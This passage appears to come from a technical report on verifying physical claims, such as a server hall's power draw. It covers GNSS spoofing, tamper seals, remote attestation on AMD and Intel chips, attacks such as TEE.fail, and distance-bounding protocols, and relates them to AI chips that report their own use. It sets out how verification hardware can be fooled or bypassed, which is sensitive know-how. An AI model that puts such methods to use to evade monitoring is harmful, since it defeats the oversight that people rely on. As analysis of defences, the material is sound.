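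The problem lasted for months. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) date the revocation to November 2025. The following April, they reported in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* that one approved checking tool still showed an AI image signed by a Z6III as valid. Another showed it as invalid, and neither mentioned the revocation. The C2PA standard makes checking for revocation optional to protect users' privacy. Golaszewski and colleagues also found that they could replace the timestamp on a signed image without detection, because nothing in the signed data refers to it. On Google's Pixel 10 Pro, they could change the recorded GPS location because the phone stores it in a part of the file that the signature does not protect. These flaws make something like replay and relocation possible, even though the signature algorithm is sound.

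An obvious fix is to start the protection earlier. *Signing Right Away* (2025) proposes a camera in which an authenticated image sensor sends its data over a protected hardware path to a secure part of the processor, which signs the result. Young and colleagues similarly argue that designers of secure hardware in general also have to account for what goes into it. Such a camera would probably have blocked Horshack's pug, but it would still sign a photograph of a screen, because light from the screen reaches the sensor normally.

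### Satellite signals that arrive late

To guard against relocation, a meter can include a satellite-navigation receiver and sign its position along with each reading, but cryptography protects only part of the evidence the receiver uses to calculate that position.

Each navigation satellite broadcasts its orbit and the time of transmission, and the receiver notes when each signal arrives. Write x for the receiver's position, sₖ for the position of satellite k, c for the speed of light and b for the error in the receiver's cheap clock. The apparent distance to satellite k is

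ρₖ = |x − sₖ| + c·b + c·dₖ,

where dₖ is any extra delay that someone has added to that signal. The receiver assumes that every dₖ is zero. It then has four unknowns, which are the three coordinates of x and the clock error b, so it needs at least four satellites. If somebody delays all the signals by the same amount, the receiver absorbs the delay into b and still computes the right position, though its clock will be wrong. Unequal delays shift the position. A delay of 10 microseconds on one signal adds 3 kilometres to the apparent distance to that satellite.

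Galileo, the European Union's satellite system, has authenticated its navigation messages since 24 July 2025. The satellite broadcasts its data with a short tag computed from a secret key, and releases the key only later, when it is too late for a forger to use it. The receiver stores the data and the tag, checks that the released key belongs to a chain that starts from a signed root, and recomputes the tag. The receiver needs its own roughly correct clock, because otherwise a forger could pass off messages made with keys that are already public.

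So the receiver can tell that a message came from Galileo and that nobody has changed it, but not whether it arrived when it should have. Motallebighomi, Sathaye and colleagues (2022), in *Cryptography Is Not Enough*, rebroadcast satellite signals with altered delays and made receivers report positions up to about 4,000 kilometres away, without changing the messages. Commercial receivers could not yet check authenticated messages, so the team used ordinary signals. They also assumed a receiver with no other defences against spoofing. Neither limitation affects the main point, since the attack does not alter anything that authentication checks. The European Union's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) Service Definition Document (SDD)* (2025) warns that the service does not by itself guarantee the authenticity of a computed position.

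Galileo is now extending authentication to the ranging signal, the coded pattern whose arrival the receiver times. In the new Signal Authentication Service, satellites encrypt this pattern on one frequency, so a forger who does not know the pattern cannot generate it ahead of time. The receiver downloads short pieces of the pattern in advance, locked with keys that Galileo has not yet released, and records the radio signal at the scheduled moments. When Galileo releases a key, the receiver unlocks the piece and searches its recording for a match at about the expected delay. The European GNSS Service Centre dates the first tests to 3 December 2025 and expects the final configuration within 2026 (*Galileo Signal Authentication Service underway*). In *GalSAS-SDR-SIM* (August 2026), Wang, Zhang and colleagues still described the service as under development, and built a simulator because researchers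 had little access to real signals.

Even then, someone could record everything an antenna receives and rebroadcast it elsewhere without knowing any of the codes. A receiver that hears only the rebroadcast computes the position of the recording antenna. The extra delay shows up only as a clock error, so the receiver can detect the rebroadcast only if it has an accurate enough independent clock.

Navigation security usually protects the receiver's owner against outsiders, but in the server hall the owner is the one who might cheat. The operator controls the room and could without much difficulty block the meter's satellite signals and feed its antenna any signals they choose. An authenticated position is therefore much weaker evidence when the prover controls the receiver.

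### Protecting the meter itself

Tampering and substitution require access to the device, so designers try to protect the casing and the key. They use three grades of protection, each relying on a different assumption.

A tamper-evident device shows visible or measurable signs after someone opens it. Its protection depends on an inspector checking it and recognising the signs, and on the attacker being unable to repair the damage or fit a convincing replacement. A tamper-resistant device is hard to open or read, perhaps because its maker has buried the chip in hard resin. It is safe only if the attacker has less time, money and skill than the designer allowed for. A tamper-responding device detects an intrusion and erases its key. Its protection depends on the detectors covering every route in and always having power, and on the key being erased before the attacker can reach it. Erasing the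 key also makes the meter useless, so the verifier has to decide what to do when an operator claims that an accident, such as a forklift hitting the meter, triggered the erasure.

It is unclear how well any of these would hold up against a government. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists robust protection against well-resourced attackers, potentially including states, among the open challenges for AI chips that would report on their own use. A meter meant to hold a state to an agreement would face the same attackers.

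A physically unclonable function addresses the problem of copied keys. It is an object, often a circuit, whose responses to challenges depend on random irregularities from its manufacture. The chip in the temperature scheme of Rührmair and colleagues is an example. The verifier can check the responses against a private list, as in that scheme, or the chip can use the irregularities to regenerate its key each time it starts, so that the key isn't stored in memory while the power is off.

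The responses are slightly noisy, so the verifier has to tolerate some errors. Say that a response is 128 bits long and that each bit flips with probability 0.05. The genuine object makes about 6 errors on average. If the verifier accepts up to 20, the genuine object almost never fails, while someone who guesses every bit at random passes with probability

(C(128,0) + C(128,1) + … + C(128,20)) / 2¹²⁸ ≈ 2⁻⁵¹,

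or about one in two million billion.

This calculation covers only guessing. The scheme also assumes that nobody can build a second object with the same responses or predict new responses from old ones. The second assumption is weaker for some designs, because researchers have trained models that predict a circuit's responses after seeing enough examples. Even a perfect unclonable object doesn't prevent relocation or spoofing. It would show that the verifier is communicating with the original meter, but that meter could be attached to the wrong cable.

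### The record of tamper-indicating seals

Seals are the most common form of tamper evidence, and they have an unusually good test record. *Better Approaches to Physical Tamper Detection* (Johnston and Warner, 2010) distinguishes seals from locks, which delay or discourage entry, while a seal only leaves evidence of it. Defeating a seal means opening it and resealing it, with the original or a counterfeit, without the inspector noticing. Ripping it off does not count, because the inspector will see that it is missing.

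The Vulnerability Assessment Team at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States spent years attacking seals of every kind. An early study, *Vulnerability assessment of passive tamper-indicating seals*, covered 79 designs, and the team defeated all of them. Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco (2002), in *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices*, added 198 more, with the same result. Johnston (2006), in *New Research on Tamper-Indicting Seals*, summarises the 244 that the team studied most closely:

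| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Seals defeated | 244 of 244 |
| Successful attacks developed | 393 |
| Time for the fastest attack on each seal | median 43 seconds, mean 1.4 minutes |
| Time to devise a successful attack | median 12 minutes, mean 2.3 hours |
| Cost of tools and supplies | median $5, mean $78 |

The most expensive seal cost about 10,000 times as much as the cheapest, but price had little to do with security. On average, an extra dollar bought 0.3 seconds more resistance. More than half of the 244 seals were used in critical applications, and 19 per cent played some role in nuclear safeguards, the inspections that check whether states are diverting nuclear material.

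There are reasons to discount these figures a little. The times are for a well-practised attacker with the seal in reach. Johnston's team confirmed only 7 per cent of the attacks in rigorous blind tests with people who used or inspected the seals. Another 7 per cent passed more informal tests. For 22 per cent the users agreed after a demonstration, for 30 per cent they agreed after a briefing, and for the other 34 per cent the team relied on its own judgment. The team was also developing its own seals, which gave it some incentive to find fault with existing ones. But it was a small group using cheap, low-tech methods, so a state could presumably do better. The inspectors are also part of the problem. In a separate test in 2006, a college student tampered with packaged products, and 71 tamper-detection experts did no better than random guessing at spotting it.

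That result affects what the verifier should conclude from an intact seal. Suppose the verifier thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the operator has opened the meter. If an inspector catches half of all opened meters and never raises a false alarm, a clean inspection should lower the figure to 0.05/0.95, or about 5 per cent. If the inspector is guessing, the figure should stay at 10 per cent.

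Johnston judged that 60 per cent of the attacks had simple and cheap countermeasures, most often changes in how people install and inspect the seals, and that another 27 per cent had feasible but harder ones. He also argued that ordinary seals have the wrong design because they must preserve evidence of an intrusion until somebody looks, which gives the attacker time to remove it. The team built nearly two dozen prototypes that instead hold a secret from the moment of installation and erase it when someone opens the seal, so the attacker has to recover something that no longer exists. This is essentially tamper response followed by an inspection. By 2010 Johnston and Warner were listing the prototypes' problems, including battery life, false alarms and the possibility of sneaking past the sensors. They also complained that nobody was interested in better seals.

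### Active sensing

The protections described so far do not prevent spoofing, in which the attacker leaves the device alone. Active sensing is one of the few techniques that address it directly. A passive sensor, such as a thermometer or a current transformer, measures whatever arrives, while an active sensor, such as radar, sends out a signal and measures what comes back. If the outgoing signal is random, it can serve as a challenge, much like the random number in a signed message, except that the response must come from the physical world.

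In the simplest version, the sensor switches its signal off at random moments. A genuine echo then stops almost at once, but an attacker transmitting a false echo continues until they notice the silence and react. If the attacker needs 1 microsecond to react and the sensor samples every 0.1 microseconds, about ten samples contain a signal that should not be there.

Sending a random pattern makes it harder to fake a shorter distance. Suppose a radar sends 20 random bits towards an object 30 metres away. The true echo returns after 200 nanoseconds. Someone who wants the object to seem nearer has to send the pattern back sooner, which may mean sending bits before receiving them, and the chance of guessing all 20 is about one in a million. Making the object seem farther away is easier, because an attacker who can suppress the true echo can receive the pattern and return it late. Satellite navigation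 signals are easy to delay for the same reason, and protocols that set an upper limit on distance rely on the difficulty of replying early.

Active sensing could even help detect the bypass cable. Engineers already locate cable faults by sending in a pulse and timing its reflections, and a junction also reflects part of a pulse. A meter that sent pulses of random shape up the supply cable might therefore detect the point where a bypass branches off, although electrical noise in a working building would make this harder.

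The operator could build the junction so that it reflects very little, feed the hidden servers from a generator that has no connection to the metered cable, or cancel the reflection with an opposite signal. A pulse takes about 250 nanoseconds to travel 50 metres along a cable, at roughly two-thirds of the speed of light, while a radio signal covers the same distance in about 170, so a radio link beside the cable would give the operator's equipment about 80 nanoseconds of warning. Whether this is long enough to prepare the cancelling signal depends on how good the operator's electronics are, which the verifier would have to estimate in advance.

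Speed is irrelevant when the attacker changes the real conditions around the sensor. If somebody did aim a hairdryer at the weather station near Paris, the air at the thermometer really was warm, and a thermometer that tested itself with random pulses of heat would have passed the test.

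## Remote attestation and the trust it places in hardware

A meter's signatures stay valid even after a technician changes its calibration constant. Remote attestation partly addresses this problem. As a device starts up, a chip inside it hashes the software being loaded and later signs a report containing the hash. A distant verifier who knows the hash of the correct software can then tell whether the device loaded different software at startup.

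Suppose the meter in the server hall is only a current transformer and a converter, and it sends its samples to a server the operator owns. A program on that server applies the calibration constant, calculates the power, and reports at the end of the month whether the power stayed within 1,000 kilowatts in every minute. The verifier has read this program and accepts it, but the operator could run a different one that always reports "yes".

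Many server chips now offer a trusted execution environment, which runs a program while preventing the rest of the machine, including its operating system and administrators, from reading or changing the program's data. The Town Crier oracle runs inside one. Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail* lists cryptocurrency transactions, encrypted chats and the training of proprietary AI models among current uses. The typical user is a company that rents a cloud machine and wants to keep the provider's staff away from its data. It uses remote attestation to check that the protected program is the one it sent. In the server hall, the verifier wants to check a program that the operator runs on its own machine.

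### From a fused secret to a signed report

Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, describe the system that AMD builds into its server processors. SEV-SNP protects a whole virtual machine, which is a simulated computer running inside a real one. For the hall's server it would work like this:

1. Key. During manufacture, AMD fuses secret values into each chip. A small security processor on the chip derives a signing key from those values and from the version numbers of the chip's firmware. Each chip therefore has its own key, and a firmware update gives it a new one.
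2. Measurement. When the operator starts the virtual machine, the security processor goes through its initial memory in blocks called pages and keeps a running hash. After page k the hash is Dₖ = H(Dₖ₋₁, H(Pₖ), aₖ, tₖ), where Pₖ is the page's contents, aₖ its address and tₖ its type and permissions. Changing one byte, or loading the pages in a different order, changes the final value, which is the measurement.
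3. Report. The program asks the security processor for a report and supplies up to 64 bytes of its own. Here it supplies a hash of the verifier's latest random number together with its verdict on the month. The security processor puts these bytes, the measurement, the firmware version and the chip's identifier into a report of about a kilobyte, and signs it.
4. Certificates. AMD's root key signs an intermediate key for each family of chips, and the intermediate key signs a certificate for this chip's key at this firmware version.
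5. Check. The verifier, which in this role is often called the relying party, already has a copy of AMD's public root key. It downloads the certificates, checks each signature, and makes sure that AMD has not revoked any of them. It then compares the measurement with the one it expects, rejects outdated firmware and debugging modes, and checks the 64 bytes against its random number and the verdict.

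The last comparisons, including the check of the measurement against its expected value, are easy to neglect. A report with a valid signature but the wrong measurement shows only that a genuine AMD chip ran some program.

### What the verifier learns

If every check passes and nobody else has the chip's key, the verifier can conclude that a virtual machine started from exactly this code on a chip with this key, and that something inside the virtual machine supplied this verdict after the verifier chose its random number. This rules out the substitute program that always outputs "yes".

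Remote attestation does not show that the samples were true. They reach the program through equipment and software that the operator controls, and Asad and colleagues note that a protected machine generally cannot directly validate what an input device sends it. The converter could sign its samples, which would stop the operator from inventing them without the converter's key. But if the operator has run a bypass cable around the transformer, the correct program will still calculate 0.9 megawatts from genuine samples.

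The report also does not show where the chip is. The server could be in the hall, or in a garage in another country with the samples arriving over the internet. The verifier can use the identifier to determine which chip signed, but AMD has no record of the room it is in.

The verifier also cannot tell who has opened the server's case. Current AMD firmware tests the memory at start-up for one known kind of physical manipulation, and the attestation report records that the test finished. A general record of who has opened the server would require something like the tamper protection on a meter.

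The measurement covers only the program's state at launch. If a bug lets the operator take control of the program an hour later, the measurement stays the same.

### Attacks since 2025

Remote attestation assumes that the chip has kept its key secret. In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks that cost very little but require physical access to a server.

| Attack | Cost of equipment | Target | Outcome |
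|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | $50 | Intel and AMD servers with DDR4 | Access to protected memory |
| WireTap | under $1,000 | Intel servers with DDR4 | Theft of keys that sign reports |
| TEE.fail | under $1,000 | Intel and AMD servers with DDR5 | Forged Intel reports, theft of keys from AMD systems, and a way around Nvidia's checks |

The cost figure for Battering RAM comes from SecurityWeek. TEE.fail, which a team from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published on 28 October 2025, is the most serious of the three attacks because it works on current systems. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, the team forged an attestation report for Intel's TDX, which protects virtual machines much as SEV-SNP does. The report contained nonsense in place of the measurements, yet it verified at Intel's highest trust level. The Hacker News' *New TEE.fail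 Side-Channel Attack* (2025) quotes the team as saying that some of the stolen keys came from "fully updated machines in trusted status", so a verifier that insisted on the latest updates would have accepted them.

In the summary given by Shen and Qin (2026) in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, TEE.fail recovered the key behind an Intel chip's reports, but on AMD systems it exposed secrets inside the protected virtual machine. Those secrets may be enough to fake a verdict. Suppose the hall's program creates its own key for signing monthly verdicts and has the chip include that key in a genuine report. Whoever steals the program's key can sign any verdict in its name without forging a report.

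Nvidia's AI chips have a similar feature that relies on an Intel or AMD protected machine, so TEE.fail undermined it too. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD* reports that an attacker can run AI workloads without any of the protections that the attestation is supposed to confirm. This bears directly on proposals for AI chips that would report on their own use.

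Shen and Qin's own attack, from May 2026, needs no physical access. Working purely in software, they recovered the root secret of an EPYC Milan processor, the first generation of AMD chips to support SEV-SNP. To see why that is worse than losing a signing key, it helps to know how AMD tried to limit the damage from leaks. In simplified form, the chip starts from a root secret R and gives firmware version v, a number from 0 to 255, the secret

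Sᵥ = H²⁵⁵⁻ᵛ(R),

which is R hashed 255 − v times. Someone who learns the secret for version 10 can hash it once more to get the secret for version 9, but cannot work backwards to version 11. So a leak from old firmware should not endanger reports from newer firmware. Someone who has R can calculate the secret for every version, and can forge a report claiming any firmware they like.

AMD replied that no action was necessary because the attack depends on an older flaw. In *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader*, the company calls the first step a legacy attack that it mitigated in 2021 and that is impossible on modern firmware. This reassures customers only if they trust the operator to install updates. The operator chooses which firmware the machine runs, and the forged report can then carry the newest version number. The verifier would do better to refuse this generation of chips altogether, which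 it can do because AMD's certificates identify the chip family.

Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections* covers another attack on AMD systems, from 2026, that could let a malicious cloud host read a protected machine's memory and forge its attestation reports.

### The physical attacks that chipmakers exclude

Security engineers design against a threat model, a list of what they assume an attacker can and cannot do. The chipmakers' main reply to the attacks of autumn 2025 was that physical attacks lie outside their threat models. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) states that the new research does not change the company's earlier position on such attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that the company does not plan to provide mitigations. Wombatech's *New physical attacks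 are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025) reports that Nvidia also excludes physical attacks, that none of the three companies makes the exclusion prominent, and that many users publicly describe their protection incorrectly.

Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objects that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". "Enclave" is another word for a trusted execution environment. A reader commented on his post that the technology is mainly meant to keep out malicious code on the same machine, and that protecting a whole computer from physical interference takes the anti-tamper mechanisms found in specialised security modules.

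For most cloud customers, the exclusion of physical attacks is tolerable. As Asad and colleagues explain, the cloud company usually both runs the software that hosts the virtual machines and owns the building. SEV-SNP treats the company as an adversary when it runs the software, but trusts it as the building's owner not to carry out invasive attacks. There is some logic to this. A hacker or rogue administrator might take over the company's software remotely, while a physical attack requires someone at the machine, and a large provider has little to gain from letting its staff attack a customer that way.

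In the server hall this logic fails, because the operator owns the machine and is also the party whose claim is being verified. The threat model assumes that the prover will not physically attack the machine, although that would be the most useful way to cheat. With a $5 million bond at stake, the price of the equipment is no obstacle, though the attack also takes skill. Intel's *More Information on Encrypted Memory Frameworks* sensibly advises relying parties to understand the physical protection of the platforms they trust, but the attestation report does not give them the information to do so.

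The operator does not need to attack the server in the hall if the verifier accepts reports from any genuine chip. Suppose a million chips of the approved model are in use and people have extracted the keys from one in 100,000. The operator could then forge passing reports with any of the ten stolen keys it can obtain. The makers can revoke a stolen key only once they learn of the theft, and a careful forger will avoid drawing attention to it. A verifier can prevent this by accepting reports only from the chip in the hall, but the operator has physical access to that chip and can try to extract its key.

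Chip makers have done slightly more than their stated positions require. According to AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, the company released firmware in December 2025 against another attack that needs physical access, though it considered the attack out of scope. Intel says some newer processors have a memory-integrity mode that further protects against attacks like Battering RAM. But the Battering RAM researchers confirmed that software and firmware updates cannot fix the flaw itself. In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) calls waiting for new hardware unrealistic. The consumer version of SGX, one of Intel's trusted execution environments, resisted this class of attack, but Intel has discontinued it, partly for performance reasons.

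The operator could go back to a zero-knowledge proof for the arithmetic in the hall, because such a proof is sound no matter who owns the computer. But the verifier still needs some hardware it has reason to trust when it wants to know what a machine did, as with AI chips that report their own use, and not just whether a calculation is right.

### Knowing which hash to expect

A measurement is a hash that identifies a program but doesn't describe what the program does. If somebody has hidden a back door in the program, the chip will still measure the altered version correctly and sign an accurate report. The verifier therefore has to check that the hash matches code that people have read.

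The usual way to link a measurement to source code is a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the same source gets the same file, byte for byte. The verifier reads the source, compiles it, calculates the measurement the chip should produce, and compares it with the report. Without reproducibility, this comparison fails for trivial reasons. Asad and colleagues mention compilers that vary their output, software libraries without fixed versions, and timestamps embedded in the program, any of which changes the hash. The verifier has to reproduce everything the chip measures, which in a typical setup includes the virtual machine's firmware, the operating system kernel and the kernel's start-up settings.

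With a reproducible build, the verifier no longer has to trust the operator or the program's supplier to provide a file that matches the source code. It relies instead on the people who read the source code to notice mistakes, and on the compiler. If someone has planted a fault in a compiler that everybody uses, everybody will reproduce the same faulty program.

Readers also need to look for anything the program loads after it starts, because the chip does not measure it. If the program reads its calibration constant from a file on the server's disk, the operator can lower the constant and the measurement will still match. Building the constant into the measured program is a simple fix, but a reviewer has to spot the problem first.

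Some verifiers find it tedious to recalculate hashes for every update. AMD also lets the owner of the software sign the expected measurement in advance. The chip will not start anything else, and its reports identify the key that authorised the launch. A verifier can then accept any version that an approved signer has authorised. This saves work, but the verifier must trust the signer's judgment about each new version, so the operator of the hall should not be the signer.

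### Who vouches for the machine

Reproducible builds do not protect against physical attacks. Several groups have tried to address these attacks by adding evidence that the chip is somewhere an attacker cannot reach.

Sakurai's TEE Anchor, published in September 2026, is the simplest of these designs. An organisation that manages a set of machines reads each chip's unique identifier and signs a certificate for it. The verifier checks the chip's report as usual, then checks that the organisation has certified the identifier in the maker's evidence. An attacker who uses a key stolen from a machine outside the set fails, because the maker's certificate ties that key to a chip the organisation has not certified. If the organisation sells a machine or discovers a break-in, it can revoke the machine's certificate without waiting for the chipmaker.

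The design covers Intel, AMD and Arm chips. In Sakurai's tests, the extra check took about 5 milliseconds on Intel systems. The Arm version ran only in an emulator because no production hardware existed yet. Other schemes work only with one maker's chips. AMD can issue special signing keys to cloud companies. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) proposes a format for signed statements that a particular Intel machine belongs to a named owner.

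TEE Anchor requires the verifier to trust the organisation's physical security and purchasing. Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers who can reach the organisation's machines. If the hall's operator signed the certificates, they would show only that the operator claims the servers as its own, which nobody disputes. Somebody else, such as an inspectorate, would have to sign them.

*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) adds a second piece of hardware, the Trusted Platform Module (TPM). Many servers contain this security component, which records hashes of the software loaded at start-up and signs them with its own key. The cloud company certifies that key, and the verifier receives a TPM record along with the processor's report. A cheat might run the program on a machine at home and forward the TPM's part of the exchange to a genuine machine in a data centre. To prevent this,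 the protocol compares hashes that appear in both the record and the report. When a customer rents an entire physical server and controls its software, the report also includes a hash of the TPM-protected key, so the two must come from the same machine. Rezabek and colleagues built a prototype on Intel machines at Google and proved, within a formal model, that the scheme withstands a host whose software is entirely malicious.

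The proof assumes that the cloud company does not tamper with its own hardware. The argument for this is that the company would lose far more in reputation and future business if an attack were discovered than it could gain from one. This is persuasive for a big provider with thousands of customers and no stake in the claim. It is weaker if the provider is under pressure from a government that wants the claim to pass, and it fails for the hall's own operator. The operator could give up control of the calculation by sending the samples to a program in an unconnected company's data centre, but the transformer and the converter would have to stay in the hall.

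The verifier can also consult a register, such as the one Google publishes. According to Flashbots, the research company behind much of the Proof of Cloud work, people can look up an Intel chip's identifier there to see whether the machine belongs to Google. The verifier then depends on Google to keep the list accurate. In the Proof of Cloud Alliance, as Sakurai describes it, several independent organisations jointly maintain a register that matches chips to physical locations. Members may see a machine in person or attach tamper-evident radio tags, and each addition needs a majority vote. Sakurai considers this expensive compared with TEE Anchor. The expense could be worthwhile for parties that distrust each other, as the two sides of a treaty might, because no member can add a machine alone.

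All of these endorsements are vulnerable if the prover has the machine before the inspectors do. The operator could buy a server and extract its keys before inviting the inspectors to certify the chip. Reports forged with those keys would carry the certified identifier and pass every check. Sakurai assumes, as do Rezabek and colleagues, that machines arrive uncompromised or that the organisation clears any dangerous data when it installs them. Clearing stored keys would not remove a secret fused into the chip, such as the one Shen and Qin recovered. The inspectors would do better to buy the server themselves, from a shop the operator could not predict, and install it under seal.

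The certificate records where the chip was on the day the certificate was signed. If the operator later defeats the seal and moves the server out of the hall, the chip's identifier will still match the certificate until somebody notices and revokes it. To detect the move without a visit, the verifier needs fresh evidence of the chip's location. It can get some by using its own clock to measure how long the chip takes to answer from a distance.

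## Distance bounding with a single prover

Nothing travels faster than light, so a server a thousand kilometres away cannot answer a surprise question as soon as a server across the street can, even if their answers are identical. A distance-bounding protocol uses this fact to set an upper limit on how far away the responder is.

The protocol has to resist relay attacks, in which a cheat forwards a challenge to a distant device and sends its answer back. The mathematician John Conway described the idea in 1976 with a chess puzzle. A beginner plays two grandmasters by post and copies each one's moves to the other, winning one game or drawing both. Ordinary cryptography doesn't prevent relay attacks, because every message in a relay is genuine. *Security of Distance-Bounding*, a 2017 survey by Avoine, Bingöl and colleagues, describes working relays against keyless car entry and British chip-and-PIN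 cards. In the card attack, the victim types a PIN to pay for something cheap while an accomplice in another shop uses the same card and PIN to buy something expensive.

Other ways of judging distance are easy to fool. A cheat can boost a radio signal so that it seems to come from nearby. If the verifier asks the device to sign the time at which the challenge arrived, a dishonest device can sign an earlier time. The verifier is safer timing the whole round trip on its own clock.

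### From a round trip to a distance

Suppose the verifier keeps a timing device in a locked gatehouse 60 metres from the server that calculates the hall's power. The timing device sends a challenge by radio, and the answer arrives after a time t. If the server is at distance d, the signals spend at least 2d/c travelling, where c is the speed of light. The server also needs some time tₚ to work out its answer. So t ≥ 2d/c + tₚ, which rearranges to

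d ≤ c(t − tₚ)/2.

If the round trip t takes 470 nanoseconds and the assumed processing time tₚ is 50, the server is at most 63 metres away. The verifier measures t itself, but tₚ is a trusted input. An operator who speeds up the server so that it answers in 10 nanoseconds could put it 69 metres away, and the verifier would still calculate 63. Each nanosecond by which tₚ overstates the real processing time adds 15 centimetres to the possible distance. The verifier can avoid trusting tₚ by setting it to zero, which here raises the limit to 70.5 metres.

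Distance bounding works only if the prover takes almost no time to compute its answer. Avoine and colleagues give the example of a smart token that needs 100 milliseconds for a cryptographic calculation, with a variation of 0.1 per cent. That variation alone is 0.1 milliseconds, which changes the measured distance by 15 kilometres.

### One bit at a time

Brands and Chaum (1994), in *Distance-Bounding Protocols*, a paper they presented in 1993, solved this by moving the slow cryptography outside the timed part. For the server in the hall, their protocol works like this:

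1. Commitment. The server picks n secret random bits, m₁ to mₙ, and sends the verifier a commitment to them.
2. Timed exchange. In round i, the verifier starts its clock and sends a random bit cᵢ. The server immediately returns rᵢ = cᵢ ⊕ mᵢ, which is 0 if the two bits are equal and 1 if they differ. The verifier stops its clock. They do this n times.
3. Signature. The server opens the commitment and signs the full list of challenges and responses.
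4. Check. The verifier accepts if the signature is valid, every response matches the opened bits, and every round was fast enough.

Comparing two bits takes only a few logic gates, so tₚ is tiny. The commitment stops a distant server from cheating by sending a random rᵢ before the challenge arrives and later claiming whichever mᵢ makes rᵢ correct. Once committed, the server has to guess cᵢ to answer early, and it is right half the time.

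The signature protects against an outsider. Without it, someone near the gatehouse could send a distant server invented challenges in advance, work out its secret bits from the replies, and then answer the verifier on time. Because the server signs the challenges it received, this attack succeeds only if every invented challenge matches the verifier's. Either kind of cheat succeeds with probability (1/2)ⁿ.

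In 2005, Gerhard Hancke and Markus Kuhn published a simpler protocol for the cheap radio tags in door passes, summarised in their poster *An RFID distance bounding protocol*. The verifier and the tag share a secret key. They exchange random numbers, and each uses the key to compute the same two rows of n bits from them. In round i, the verifier's challenge selects one of the rows, and the tag returns the i-th bit of that row. The tag needs no commitment or final signature.

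The simplicity makes guessing easier. An outsider can still query the tag in advance, once per round, with a guessed challenge. Half the time the guess is right and the outsider learns the correct response. Otherwise they learn the bit from the wrong row and have to guess the response, which works half the time. Their chance of answering correctly in each round is therefore 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4. A dishonest prover who answers before the challenge arrives has the same chance, since the two rows agree in about half the positions and the prover has to guess in the others.

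Brands and Chaum's protocol needs 64 rounds to reduce the probability of successful cheating to 2⁻⁶⁴, about one in 18 billion billion. Hancke and Kuhn's needs 155, because (3/4)¹⁵⁵ is the first power of 3/4 below that figure. At under half a microsecond each, the extra 91 rounds would take the verifier in the gatehouse less than 46 microseconds. A verifier that accepts a few wrong bits because of radio noise needs more rounds with either protocol.

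### Four frauds and what resists them

Researchers distinguish four main ways of making a prover seem nearer than it is.

- Distance fraud: a dishonest prover cheats alone, for example by answering early.
- Mafia fraud: an outsider relays messages between the verifier and an honest but distant prover. The chess player and the card thieves do this.
- Terrorist fraud: a dishonest, distant prover helps an accomplice near the verifier to pass, but doesn't give the accomplice its long-term key.
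- Distance hijacking: a dishonest, distant prover takes credit for a timed exchange that an honest prover near the verifier carried out.

| Protocol | Distance fraud | Mafia fraud | Terrorist fraud | Distance hijacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brands and Chaum | succeeds with probability (1/2)ⁿ | (1/2)ⁿ | always succeeds | succeeds |
| Hancke and Kuhn | (3/4)ⁿ | (3/4)ⁿ | always succeeds | no attack found if no other protocol is in use nearby |
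| Bussard and Bagga | at least 1/2 | (1/2)ⁿ | 1/2 | no attack found if no other protocol is in use nearby |

Terrorist fraud is easy against the first two. In Brands and Chaum's protocol, the distant server tells its accomplice the secret bits, the accomplice answers on time and reports the challenges, and the server signs them. Bussard and Bagga tried to discourage this in 2005 with two rows of bits that together reveal the key, so a prover who gives an accomplice both rows also gives away its identity. Avoine and colleagues report that later researchers broke this too. If the first row is half the key, the second row is identical or almost identical to it, so the prover can answer nearly every challenge before it arrives.

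The defence would be weak in any case if the prover is willing to share its key. The hall's operator, for example, could give the key to an employee. Clulow, Hancke and colleagues left this kind of collusion out of their analysis in *So Near and Yet So Far* because a dishonest prover can always give an accomplice all its keys.

Distance hijacking is the most recent of the four. Cremers, Rasmussen and colleagues introduced it in 2012 in *Distance Hijacking Attacks on Distance Bounding Protocols* and found attacks on 10 of the 19 protocols they examined. Suppose the operator has shipped server A abroad but still has server B in the hall. B commits to its bits and answers the verifier's challenges on time. The operator then blocks B's signature, and A signs the same list with its own key, so the verifier concludes that A is 60 metres away.

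Encrypting the untimed messages does not prevent this, because A can pose as a verifier to B and pass on what it learns. The better fix is to include the prover's name in the commitment. A then cannot commit to B's bits under its own name, because B keeps them secret until the timed exchange is over.

With a chip, the prover's role is split between the operator, who makes the claim and has reason to lie, and the chip, which holds the key and calculates the answers. As long as the chip follows its instructions and keeps the key secret even from the operator, the operator is in the same position as the outsider in mafia fraud, and the Brands-Chaum and Hancke-Kuhn protocols both work well. If the operator can reprogram the chip or extract its key, the other frauds become possible.

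### Time hidden in the radio link

The odds in the table assume that an attacker can save time only by guessing bits. Ordinary radio equipment gives attackers several other opportunities.

Most radio links are slower than they could be because engineers design them to be reliable. Suppose each bit lasts 1 microsecond and a normal receiver decides halfway through whether it is a 0 or a 1. Avoine and colleagues point out that an attacker with a better receiver might decide after 0.1 microseconds. The attacker then has 0.4 microseconds to relay the bit without a visible delay, enough to hide 60 metres of distance.

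Timing a whole packet is worse, because a dishonest prover needs to guess only a little of it. Clulow and colleagues showed that the prover can guess the last bit of the challenge and start its reply early. Each bit guessed saves up to two bit periods, or 2 microseconds in this example, which makes the prover appear up to 300 metres closer. Guessing ten bits makes it appear up to 3 kilometres closer and works about once in a thousand tries, and the prover can keep trying if the verifier tolerates failures. Three published protocols had this weakness. Packet headers and checksums also give a dishonest prover time, since it can send its own header while still receiving the end of the challenge.

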